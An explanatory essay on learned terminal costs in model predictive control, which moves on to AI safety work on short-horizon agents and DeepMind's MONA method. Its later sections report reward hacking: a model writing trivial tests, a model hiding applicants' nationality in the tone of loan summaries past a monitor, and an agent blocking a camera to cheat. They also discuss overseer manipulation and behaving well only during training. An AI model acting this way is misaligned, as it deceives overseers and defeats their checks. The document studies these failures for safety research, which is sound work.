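These planners maximise reward instead of minimising cost, so a high value is good and the terminal cost becomes a terminal value. A planner of the TD-MPC type chooses each action as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses the latest observation into a latent state z, a list of numbers that the other networks work with.
2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of N actions. A learned policy proposes some of them, and the rest are random.
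3. For each candidate, a dynamics network predicts the latent state after every action, and a reward network predicts the reward.
4. The planner scores the candidate by its discounted rewards plus the discounted value of the last latent state: r(0) + γr(1) + … + γᴺ⁻¹r(N−1) + γᴺV(z(N)).
5. It shifts its sampling towards the candidates with the highest scores and repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times.
6. It carries out the first action, observes the result and starts again.

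To train V, the system takes a step from its stored experience and moves its estimate for the first state towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. TD-MPC2 gets the value in step 4 by having the policy choose an action in the last state and then rating that action. *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value from the state alone, because its policy builds up each action over many rounds of computation and would take too long to run at the end of every candidate.

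These steps include no terminal set, and the training does not enforce the descent condition, so the stability proofs for terminal costs don't apply. Any theoretical analysis has to start from the size of the error in V.

### How much can a wrong value cost?

Suppose the learned value is never off by more than e, and the model and the optimiser are perfect. The error enters a plan's score multiplied by γᴺ. The planner may overrate a bad plan by γᴺe and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so the plan it picks is at most 2γᴺe worse than the best one. If it carries out the whole plan before planning again, it can make such a mistake once every N steps. Adding up the discounted mistakes gives

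loss ≤ 2γᴺe/(1 − γᴺ),

where the loss is the shortfall in total discounted reward compared with the optimum. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses the loss in terms of three errors: in the value, in the model and in the optimisation. With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the formula gives 18 for N = 1, 2.9 for N = 5 and 1.1 for N = 10.

A planner with a moving horizon can do worse than this because it replans at every step and can make a new mistake each time, so the denominator becomes 1 − γ. Suppose an agent loses 1.6 each time it waits instead of leaving a room, and nothing once it has left. With N = 2, suppose the learned value is 1 too high for the state just after leaving and 1 too low for the state after that. Leaving at once then scores −0.81, and waiting one step before leaving scores −0.79. An agent that carries out both steps waits once and then leaves, but one that replans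 after each step waits forever. Its total loss is 16, above the first formula's limit of 8.5.

Errors in the model, by contrast, are a reason to keep the horizon short, because they build up as the plan gets longer. If prediction errors double at every step, as they do in x+ = 2x + u, and the discount factor is 0.9, their effect on a plan's score grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. The last column of the table assumes that this effect is at most 0.01 × 1.8ᴺ.

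| Horizon N | Value error, whole plan carried out | Value error, replanning every step | Value and model error, replanning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 78 |

The best guarantee is at N = 4. Up to that point, each extra step reduces the value error by more than it increases the model error. The best horizon is longer with a better model and shorter with a better value function. The sharpness of the optimum depends on how fast the model's errors grow. In the bound from *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model term rises with the horizon but levels off, because discounting eventually outweighs the extra error.

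These are all worst cases. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* cites a more encouraging result by Dimitri Bertsekas, that planning with an approximate terminal cost amounts to one step of Newton's method on Bellman's equation. As a small error in the terminal cost gets smaller, the resulting loss in performance therefore falls much faster. This happens in the running example at N = 1, where the exact terminal weight is 31.32. With a weight of 20, which is 36 per cent too low, the closed-loop cost is 8 per cent above the optimum. With a weight of 30, which is 4 per cent too low, it is only 0.04 per cent above.

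### Trucks in traffic

The truck study tests both effects in a simulated three-lane motorway where the other drivers react to the truck. The planner looks ahead in steps of 0.4 seconds and chooses an acceleration and a lane. Its terminal cost is a value network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the planner's stage cost as the reward. Each controller ran for 100 episodes with noisy measurements.

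| Horizon N | Cost per step, no terminal cost | Cost per step, learned terminal cost | Computing time, none (ms) | Computing time, learned (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 | 1,475 | 2.5 | 29 |
| 2 | 1,769 | 585 | 4.3 | 53 |
| 3 | 830 | 329 | 6.3 | 92 |
| 4 | 1,259 | 979 | 11 | 161 |
| 5 | 754 | 1,872 | 18 | 176 |

With N = 1 and no terminal cost, the truck crashed in 86 per cent of episodes. It kept to its preferred speed as it closed in on slower vehicles, because braking added to the cost within the horizon and the benefit came after it. With the learned terminal cost, it never crashed at N = 1. Planning one step further without the terminal cost also eliminated the crashes, so the learned cost was not the only fix.

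The cost was lowest at N = 3 and then rose again, with crashes in 1 per cent of episodes at N = 5. This is consistent with two opposing errors, since the planner assumes that other vehicles hold their acceleration and stay in their lanes. The evidence that N = 3 is best is weak, because the standard deviation between episodes at that horizon was 1,488, more than four times the average cost. In a comparison without measurement noise, the cost was 1,015 at N = 3 and 257 at N = 2.

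Plans that use the learned cost are shorter but take longer to compute, because the planner has to query the network for every state in which a plan could end. Planning three steps with the network took five times as long as planning five steps without it, though all the controllers finished within the 200 milliseconds available. The study nevertheless presents the learned cost as a way to drive better with shorter plans and less computation.

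Without planning, the learned policy also never crashed, and its cost was 551, well below the 1,475 of the one-step planner that used the learned values. If those values were consistent and the model exact, a one-step plan would choose the same action as the policy. The gap must therefore come from errors in the predictions or the values, or from the wider safety distances that the planner keeps under noise, which the network never encountered in training.

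The designers also tried a finite tail cost, by simulating a simple driving rule for 10 or 20 further steps. At N = 1 the truck still crashed in 39 per cent of episodes with the shorter tail and 43 per cent with the longer one, and the longer tail led to more crashes at every horizon. The simulated traffic drifted further from the real traffic with every step, so the longer tail made dangerous plans look safe. A longer tail had strengthened the guarantee for the four water tanks because the model there was exact.

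### A reactor, a robot arm and a maze

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026) simulates a chemical reactor in which substance A turns into product B, which then decays into waste. The controller has to hold the concentration of B at a set level while the strength of the feed drifts randomly. Li and Lee start with a planner that has no terminal cost, record the costs it incurs, fit a value function to them, and plan with that function in the next round.

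After five to eight successful rounds, the squared tracking error was 77 to 86 per cent lower than the original planner's, averaging 80.5 per cent lower over five random seeds. Both planners had the same horizon, model and constraints and faced the same disturbances, so the terminal cost accounts for the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether a longer horizon or a terminal cost from a linear model would have done as well. Li and Lee learned the values in a simulation of the same reactor, and warn that more simulated data can't remove an error in the simulator.

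*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a robot arm that touches its surroundings along its whole length, for instance to roll a manikin onto its side. The planner looks ahead eight steps of 25 milliseconds, or a fifth of a second, which is far too short to plan a route through a maze of cylinders where the arm has to push and slide past obstacles. Madan and colleagues trained a value function on recorded demonstrations and added it at the end of each plan. In the maze, the arm succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the value function and in 2 of 10 without it. With so few trials, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the value function made no difference. The paper states that the controller offers no formal safety guarantees, and the system relies on a compliant low-level controller to keep contact gentle.

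A learned value can also supply the planner's whole cost. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a world model that predicts compressed representations of future observations. Planners with such a model usually pick the actions that bring the predicted representation closest to that of the goal. But two places on opposite sides of a wall may look nearly alike even though the route between them is long. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the representation so that the distance between two states' representations approximates the cost of getting from one state to the other.

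They tested this on 200 tasks in which an agent had to pass through a door in a wall, and on 80 tasks in mazes it had not seen before. The training data for the door tasks came from either small or large steps.

| Training method | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (best version) | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value as ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value as one-way distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |

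The one-way distance, which can differ between going from A to B and going from B to A, did best throughout. With an ordinary distance, the method did worse than plain prediction in the maze.

Destrade and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that the learned values are inaccurate for distant goals. One reason is that the training data contain few examples of any particular distant pair. Another is discounting. If each step short of the goal costs 1, being one step closer changes the value by γᵈ at a distance of d steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is 0.6 at 10 steps but only 0.006 at 100, which the network's errors can easily hide. These inaccuracies matter because the planner relies on the terminal value to account for the distant future.

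Large errors in a learned terminal value do not always change which plan is chosen. In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026) used the value function of a driving policy to rate the terrain along each planned path. The function severely underestimated the value of all terrain but correctly ranked smooth ground above rough ground. If a terminal value is too low by the same amount everywhere, the ranking of plans stays the same. Alavilli and colleagues still had to recalibrate the function because they weighed it against the distance to the goal. Over 64 simulated routes, their planner exceeded the vehicle's pitch limit 12 times, while a standard planner with an explicit penalty on pitch did so 84 times.

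### Language-model agents with a short view

Agents built on language models often don't search explicitly. They consider the possible next actions, take the one that looks best and repeat. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as planning with the shortest possible horizon and examine how much it hurts performance.

Wang and colleagues' main test was answering questions from a knowledge graph, a database in which links connect people, places and other things. To answer a question, the agent follows a chain of links from the question's subject. Every question had a valid path and the environment had no randomness, so failures came from the agent's choices. The researchers kept the language model fixed and changed only how the agent selected actions. They also built traps, which are first steps that score well on their own but lead to poor regions of the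 graph.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error | Accuracy on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Looking ahead helped much more than searching more widely. Beam search keeps several partial paths instead of one, but it still ranks them by how good each step looks, so it chose traps even more often than the simplest method.

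Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for planners that look N steps ahead and count everything later as zero. For a task of L steps with rewards of at most R per step, there are environments in which such a planner falls short of the optimum by at least

R × (L − 1)/(N + 1), rounded down to a whole multiple of R.

These environments place each important reward just beyond the planner's horizon. In a task of 31 steps, a planner that looks two steps ahead can miss 10 full rewards, and one that looks five steps ahead can miss 5. For a fixed horizon, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, so it has no upper bound.

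The bound applies to planners without a terminal value. With a perfect terminal value, a planner would need to look only one step ahead, as in the running example with N = 1 and F = 31.32x². The paper's case against step-by-step reasoning therefore depends on how much a model takes later consequences into account when it scores the next step. Wang and colleagues' proofs allow any score, so they don't assume that it reflects those consequences. A model trained on many long tasks may well have learned to rate a step partly by where it leads.

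The proposed remedy, FLARE, is close to MPC. The language model proposes a few actions, a tree search simulates paths three steps deep, and the model compares and scores these paths. The search passes the scores back to the first actions. The agent then takes only the best first action and searches again from the new state. In six comparisons across three question sets and two agent frameworks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time.

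In a simulated household where agents complete tasks such as moving objects, replanning after every action raised the success rate of tree search from 73.5 to 77.8 per cent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4 per cent without search. This suggests that training can give a model much of the foresight that a short planning horizon leaves out. The models in these tests date from 2024, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The lower bound holds however capable the model is, provided its planner ignores everything past the horizon.

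### Planners find the errors

The bound with e assumes that the error in the value never exceeds a fixed limit. In practice, a network is accurate where it had training data and can be very wrong elsewhere, and an optimiser tends to choose plans that end where the network overestimates the value. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will be overestimated by 3.2 on average. With only 10 plans the average is 1.5, so searching more plans makes the overestimate worse.

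A hand calculation shows that a planner can fail to stabilize the system even when its learned terminal cost is exact wherever there were data. In the running example with no limit on u, suppose the learned terminal cost equals 31.32x² between −2 and 2, where there were data, and is 10 everywhere else. From x = 1 with N = 1, the optimal action has a total cost of 31.3, but a tiny push outwards takes the state just past 2 and has a total cost of only about 11. The planner therefore pushes the state out of the region where the estimate is exact and then applies no control, so the state doubles at every step from then on. A terminal constraint that keeps x(N) between −2 and 2 restores the optimal action. The same failure can happen whether the estimate comes from experience or from human overseers.

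Lin and colleagues measured the error in TD-MPC2's value estimates on four simulated control tasks. The planner overestimated the value by 15 per cent for a hopping robot with 4 action variables and by 231 per cent for a dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action variables, the overestimate was 746 per cent on one task and 2,159 per cent on another. On the harder tasks, the overestimate did not shrink as training went on.

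Lin and colleagues explain why experience often fails to correct such errors, even though an agent that goes to an overrated state finds out that it is poor. The value network estimates how well the learned policy would do, but the planner chooses the actions and so collects the data. The planner avoids many of the poor states that the policy alone would reach, so the network has no data on them, and its errors there spread to other states through training. They address this by keeping the policy close to the planner's past actions, which takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly improves performance on the humanoid tasks.

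Planning during training can also make the learned values more accurate. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2 predicted nearly the same low value for every episode when it was trained without its planner. Training with the planner made the errors far smaller, probably because the random candidates led it to states that the policy would not have tried. The planner's data improve the values only for the states they cover.

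Other remedies change how the planner scores its candidates. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) scores each plan at every cut-off from one step to N and averages the results, so a plan can't be chosen solely because the estimate at its last state is inflated. It also averages over several dynamics models, which are unlikely to share the same mistakes. When it retrains the policy on new plans, it can subtract a penalty for plans on which the networks disagree. The penalty is optional because its effect varies between tasks, and too much caution can keep an agent from useful discoveries. The whole system needed 57 per cent fewer steps of experience to match the final performance of the planner it was based on. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) puts a similar penalty directly on the terminal value while the robot is acting.

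Li and Lee use a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty with each estimate. They compare adding three times this uncertainty to the terminal cost, ignoring it, and subtracting it. Adding it, which makes the planner cautious, led to steady improvement from round to round. Ignoring it led to frequent setbacks. Subtracting it, which draws the planner towards states where the estimates are uncertain, generally led to larger setbacks. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the cautious runs alone, Li and Lee rejected any new controller that did worse than the last one. For one seed, the planner that ignored uncertainty ended with a slightly lower error than the cautious one.

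### Bringing back guarantees

None of these remedies makes the learned value meet the descent condition. Training reduces an average error over sampled states, while the condition is an inequality that must hold at every state in the terminal set. For the truck, the designers could not find a terminal set, because other vehicles may enter its surroundings at any time after the plan ends.

One approach is to keep the classical terminal conditions and use learning for something else. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) uses a quadratic terminal cost and a terminal set much like Chen and Allgöwer's. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) also starts with a terminal cost and set that meet the stability condition. It then approximates the value function of the whole planning problem and the set of states from which the problem has a solution, so the controller can compute its action quickly.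 This approach works for systems with a known model and a fixed target, but most tasks for which people train value networks lack one or both.

Another approach is to train the network to satisfy the stability condition directly. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) represents the terminal function as a neural network and penalises it in training wherever it violates a set of Lyapunov-type inequalities. Further inequalities are meant to keep the controller from getting worse from one attempt at the task to the next. A low penalty shows that the inequalities hold at the sampled states, but the stability proof also requires them to hold at the states in between, which becomes hard to check when there are many state variables.

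*Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) asks for less. It starts from a given policy, which may itself be a learned one, and builds the terminal conditions around a point that moves along with that policy. Let W be the cost of the best plan plus the discounted cost of following the policy from that point. The paper proves that

γW(next state) ≤ W(x) − ℓ(x, u) + γᴺd,

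where d allows for error in the terminal conditions. Adding this up over all future steps, with bounded costs, shows that the closed loop's total discounted cost is at most W at the starting state plus γᴺd/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and d = 1, the extra term is 5.9 for N = 5 and 1.2 for N = 20. The designer needs a policy whose cost is known, but not the optimal value function.

This inequality bounds the discounted cost but does not by itself prove stability, because W can rise from one step to the next when γ is below 1. An engineer who needs to keep the state within firm limits can put a safety filter around the learned planner, provided a safe terminal set exists.

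## Does a terminal cost give a short-sighted AI agent long-term aims again?

Some AI safety researchers want an agent to have a short horizon so that it has no reason to prepare for the distant future, for instance by misleading the people who supervise it. A terminal cost can give the agent that reason again.

Suppose an agent must finish a task while a sensor monitors it. If it finishes honestly, it gets a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it disables the sensor first, it gets nothing now but can cheat later for a reward of 2. A one-step planner with no terminal value finishes honestly. If we add a terminal value equal to the true value of the state each action leads to, the scores become 1 + 0 and 0 + 2, and the planner disables the sensor.

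### One step ahead with the true value function

In any task, as in the running example with the perfect terminal cost, a one-step planner that counts the true value of the next state acts exactly like a planner with an unlimited horizon, apart from ties. Engineers welcome this result, but it means that shortening the horizon as a safety measure has no effect here, because the one-step planner carries out the far-sighted plan one action at a time.

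The conversion also works in the other direction. Take any rule M(s, a) that gives a score to each action a in each state s, and define a new reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next state).

M then satisfies Bellman's equation for the reward R. If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, a far-sighted agent that maximises R takes exactly the actions that M scores highest. Nobody can therefore tell from one-step scores alone whether the aims behind them are short-term or long-term, because that depends on how someone arrived at the scores.

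### How short would a safe horizon be?

If an agent's reward captured everything people care about, a shorter horizon would only do harm. The agent would use up resources for quick gains, as the short-horizon planner did when it emptied the fund and borrowed. But an agent with a short enough horizon can't cause much trouble and is easier to control.

The horizon length at which this happens depends on what the agent can do. A very capable agent might do great damage within hours, and a horizon of a few seconds is safe only if nothing terrible can happen in that time. This is why some researchers prefer an agent that gives no weight to what follows its current action.

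A short-sighted agent is of little use unless someone else supplies the foresight. A designer could in principle give it the value function of a far-sighted agent with exactly the right aims. The result would be safe, but only because the designer had assumed a safe far-sighted agent to begin with. A more promising approach is to approximate the value function in a way that people have reason to trust, for example by having them judge the possible actions.

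### Approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turns this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It addresses hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then cheating.

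The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, or a research team, but must not base the approval on what the action turns out to cause. In model predictive control terms, MONA has a horizon of one step, with the immediate reward as the stage cost and the approval as the terminal cost. Unlike an MPC planner, which computes each action as it runs, MONA shapes a policy during training.

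Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts the rewards of several steps and adds the approval at the end, which corresponds to a longer MPC horizon. Rewards beyond the cut-off still have some indirect influence, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards it collects within its current horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues draw the agent's decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action through that quantity to a reward it is trying to maximise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state and reward, and the agent tries to maximise all those rewards, so it has a control incentive on all of these states and rewards. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only on the immediate reward, the approval and the state that its action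 directly affects. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove the one-step equivalence, but present it as an advantage of MONA. If the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. If it equals the value function of a suboptimal expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

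The second result holds in the running example. Suppose the expert always applies u = −1.2x, which has a total cost of 42.8 from x = 1. A one-step planner with 42.8x² as its terminal cost applies u = −1.62x, which has a total cost of 31.9, close to the optimum of 31.3. MONA can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, which pure imitation can't do.

The theorem on incentives is compatible with the equivalence. It rules out one source of long-term aims, the agent's own future rewards, but any aims in the overseer's forecast still affect what the agent does. In the sensor example, an overseer who computes the approval from the reward alone gives 2 to disabling the sensor and 0 to finishing honestly. The agent disables the sensor because of today's approval, without regard for tomorrow's reward, yet it acts exactly like an agent with an incentive to control later states.

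### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods received the same feedback. They differed in whether a reward at a later step could reinforce an earlier action.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that trivial code could pass. For a problem about sorting lists, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged.

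Under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step, so the model could still have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test.

In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The model could get an average reward of 1 per decision if it used nationality, but at most 0.4 if it didn't. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality.

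Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the reward above 0.4 while the penalty stayed close to zero. The model had learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary. One Welsh applicant, labelled for acceptance in the data, had 355 dollars left each year after expenses, and the model described these finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it described the same figures as a concern. Under MONA, the model's reward was about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

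In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, probably because the model tended to avoid the subject before this training. The monitor's feedback was supposed to act as the approval, so the experiment is better evidence for the short horizon than for the approval.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allows up to 50 steps, while both language-model tasks had only two. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that does the task as intended and varied the horizon from one step to the full episode.

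With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it increasingly blocked the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it performed well over a range of horizons without cheating. A less accurate terminal cost likewise needed a longer horizon in the running example, but in this experiment a longer horizon also lets the agent plan the hack itself.

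The range of workable horizons was wider when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more steps. In practice, designers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

They also can't assume that a shorter horizon always means less reward or fewer hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a reward of 91, and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a long hack without planning it, if the preparations happen to earn immediate reward. If disabling the sensor in the earlier example gave an immediate reward of 1.5, a one-step planner would do it without any plan to cheat later.

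One further test suggests that MONA can also remove the hack from an agent that already uses it. Farquhar and colleagues began training with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this behavior with the intended one.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who is unsure how an action will turn out may want to try it and see. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model under training still looked only one step ahead, but the hack returned, and the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to decide by nationality.

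The incentive diagram explains this result. If the approval depends on a later decision, a path runs from the summary through that decision to a reward that counts. The agent then has an incentive to control the decision, even though someone else makes it.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What the agent can gain from |
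|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Only steps the overseer could build on |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Steps whose benefit the overseer can understand |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster expects to pay off but does not report as hacks |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
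| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Any hack, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used this kind of approval in the main experiments. The value networks in planners such as TD-MPC2 learn from rewards that an agent has collected, so they belong near the bottom of the table. Adding such a network to a one-step agent would restore long-term aims, including any that come from faults in the reward.

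The safer options limit what the agent can learn. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacks. They intended it for agents whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

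### Approval from a trained classifier

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy the researchers already knew was right. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces it with learned approval. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behavior, another estimates the probability that it belongs to the hack, and the approval is the difference between the two. The figures below for the other two methods come from data the original researchers released.

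| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent did not cheat, but it also rarely completed the task. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the hack back.

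Another problem with using this design elsewhere is that someone has to label examples of the hack to train the second classifier, and so must already be able to recognise it. MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to recognise the hack.

### Is approval safer than reward?

Short-sighted training had critics before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned its value in 2020. The main objection follows from the equivalence. An overseer who wants a capable agent must approve of actions that lead to good results, and so must predict those results. Suppose the overseer wants berries and approves of each action according to how many berries it will probably bring. If buying all the farmland would bring the most, a competent overseer will approve of that most, and the agent will learn to acquire land as a far-sighted berry collector would.

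Supporters of approval reply that a real overseer would consider more than berries, and would disapprove on noticing that the agent was taking over the region's farmland. They argue that small mistakes in approval are therefore unlikely to lead to disaster, although small mistakes in a reward can.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a task but, because of a fault in the reward function, also gets 0.1 for every step it spends moving in circles. With a discount factor of 0.995, circling forever is worth 0.1/0.005 = 20, so a far-sighted agent never finishes the task. Similarly, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of completing the course. A person rating each move would probably have disapproved of the circling.

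The critics answer that a person watching the boat could just as well have corrected the reward. They also think approval is much harder to provide than a reward. For example, it is easy to say who has won a game of Go, but very hard to rate every move at a level beyond the best players. An overseer has to understand a strategy before approving its first step, and so generally has to be more capable than the agent. Supporters hope to make overseers capable enough by giving them AI assistants, such as models that argue for and against each action.

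Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. They sometimes do. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and they don't seem to reach that view by adding up the results. Approval of this sort would not reproduce the value function of any simple goal. Whether such judgments could guide an agent through unfamiliar technical work is less clear, because the only way to rate a step there may be to ask what it leads to.

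An overseer could also rate each action after the task is over. This makes rating much easier, but it makes manipulation possible again. If ten steps of flattery leave the overseer delighted with the result, all ten will receive high approval, just as if the agent had optimised over ten steps itself. The loan experiment with the frozen copy supports this worry.

Withholding information from the overseer also causes problems. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve, but without reading it they can't judge how the novel will be received. An overseer who disapproves whenever in doubt restricts the agent to actions with obvious, immediate benefits.

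Mistaken approvals are more dangerous when they share a cause than when they are independent. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the overseer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that all ten pass is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they all stem from one false belief. The noise that Farquhar and colleagues added in Camera Dropbox was random, so the agent's tolerance of it is weak evidence of what would happen with an overseer who is consistently wrong in one direction.

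### Short-sighted training and long-term thinking

Critics and supporters agree that training an agent with rewards for one step at a time may still produce a network that plans many steps ahead. If an overseer rates actions by their likely consequences, the agent can predict the ratings best by working out those consequences itself. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may pursue hacks for other reasons, such as developers having given it a character with its own goals.

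Even an agent that cares only about its current reward may act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that can press a button to gain 1 in the current episode and lose 10 in the next. The agent may decide not to press because it reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so its reward for the current episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so its reward is 0.

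Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the loss of 10 instead falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past the thousandth, the expected loss exceeds the gain of 1, so it again refrains. An agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use might likewise behave well now for the sake of what it could do after release.

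These arguments assume an agent that reasons in a particular way about copies of itself or its own position, and *Open Problems with Myopia* has no experiments showing that trained systems do. A more basic difficulty is that any sequence of actions is optimal for some one-step goal. An agent whose only goal at each moment is "do not press the button" is perfectly short-sighted and never presses it. To know that an agent is safe, a developer has to know its goal as well as how far ahead it looks.

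Developers can also bring back a long horizon by accident when they choose among trained agents. Suppose they train 100 trading agents, each on a single day's profit, and every 50 days replace the less profitable half with copies of the other half. The daily training discourages agents from giving up profit today for more next week, but the selection favours agents that do. An engineer uses the same effect on purpose when tuning a short-horizon controller based on its closed-loop behaviour over many steps.

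## Can a terminal condition make an AI agent leave a good state behind?

An agent with a fixed deadline can do its task well and still leave a bad state behind, because its objective doesn't include anything after the deadline. In the running example, x+ = 2x + u, a planner with a four-step deadline started at 1 and left the state at 4.20. For the same reason, a household robot that has to carry a box across a room by noon may break a vase on the way. AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a side effect.

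A designer could penalise broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. An engineer who designs a terminal cost for a refinery knows what the plant will be doing after the plan ends, but nobody knows what the household will want after the robot's plan ends at noon. Researchers have therefore proposed scoring the final state by what someone could still do from it.

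### Rewarding what remains possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the present task as the first of two. The second task starts in whatever state the first one leaves behind, and the agent doesn't know what it will be. Each possible future task i is to reach some goal state. If the quickest way there from state s takes N_i(s) steps, the task is worth γ to the power N_i(s), and it is worth nothing if the goal is out of reach. For ending in state s, the agent gets an extra reward of

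β × the sum over all tasks i of F(i) × γ^N_i(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i and β is a weight. Krakovna and colleagues make all goal states equally likely. They set β as high as they can without keeping the agent from completing its present task.

The agent also receives 1 − γ times this amount at every earlier step, because the discount factor γ is interpreted as the probability that the present task continues. Without discounting, the agent receives the reward only for the final state, so the reward is a terminal cost with the opposite sign.

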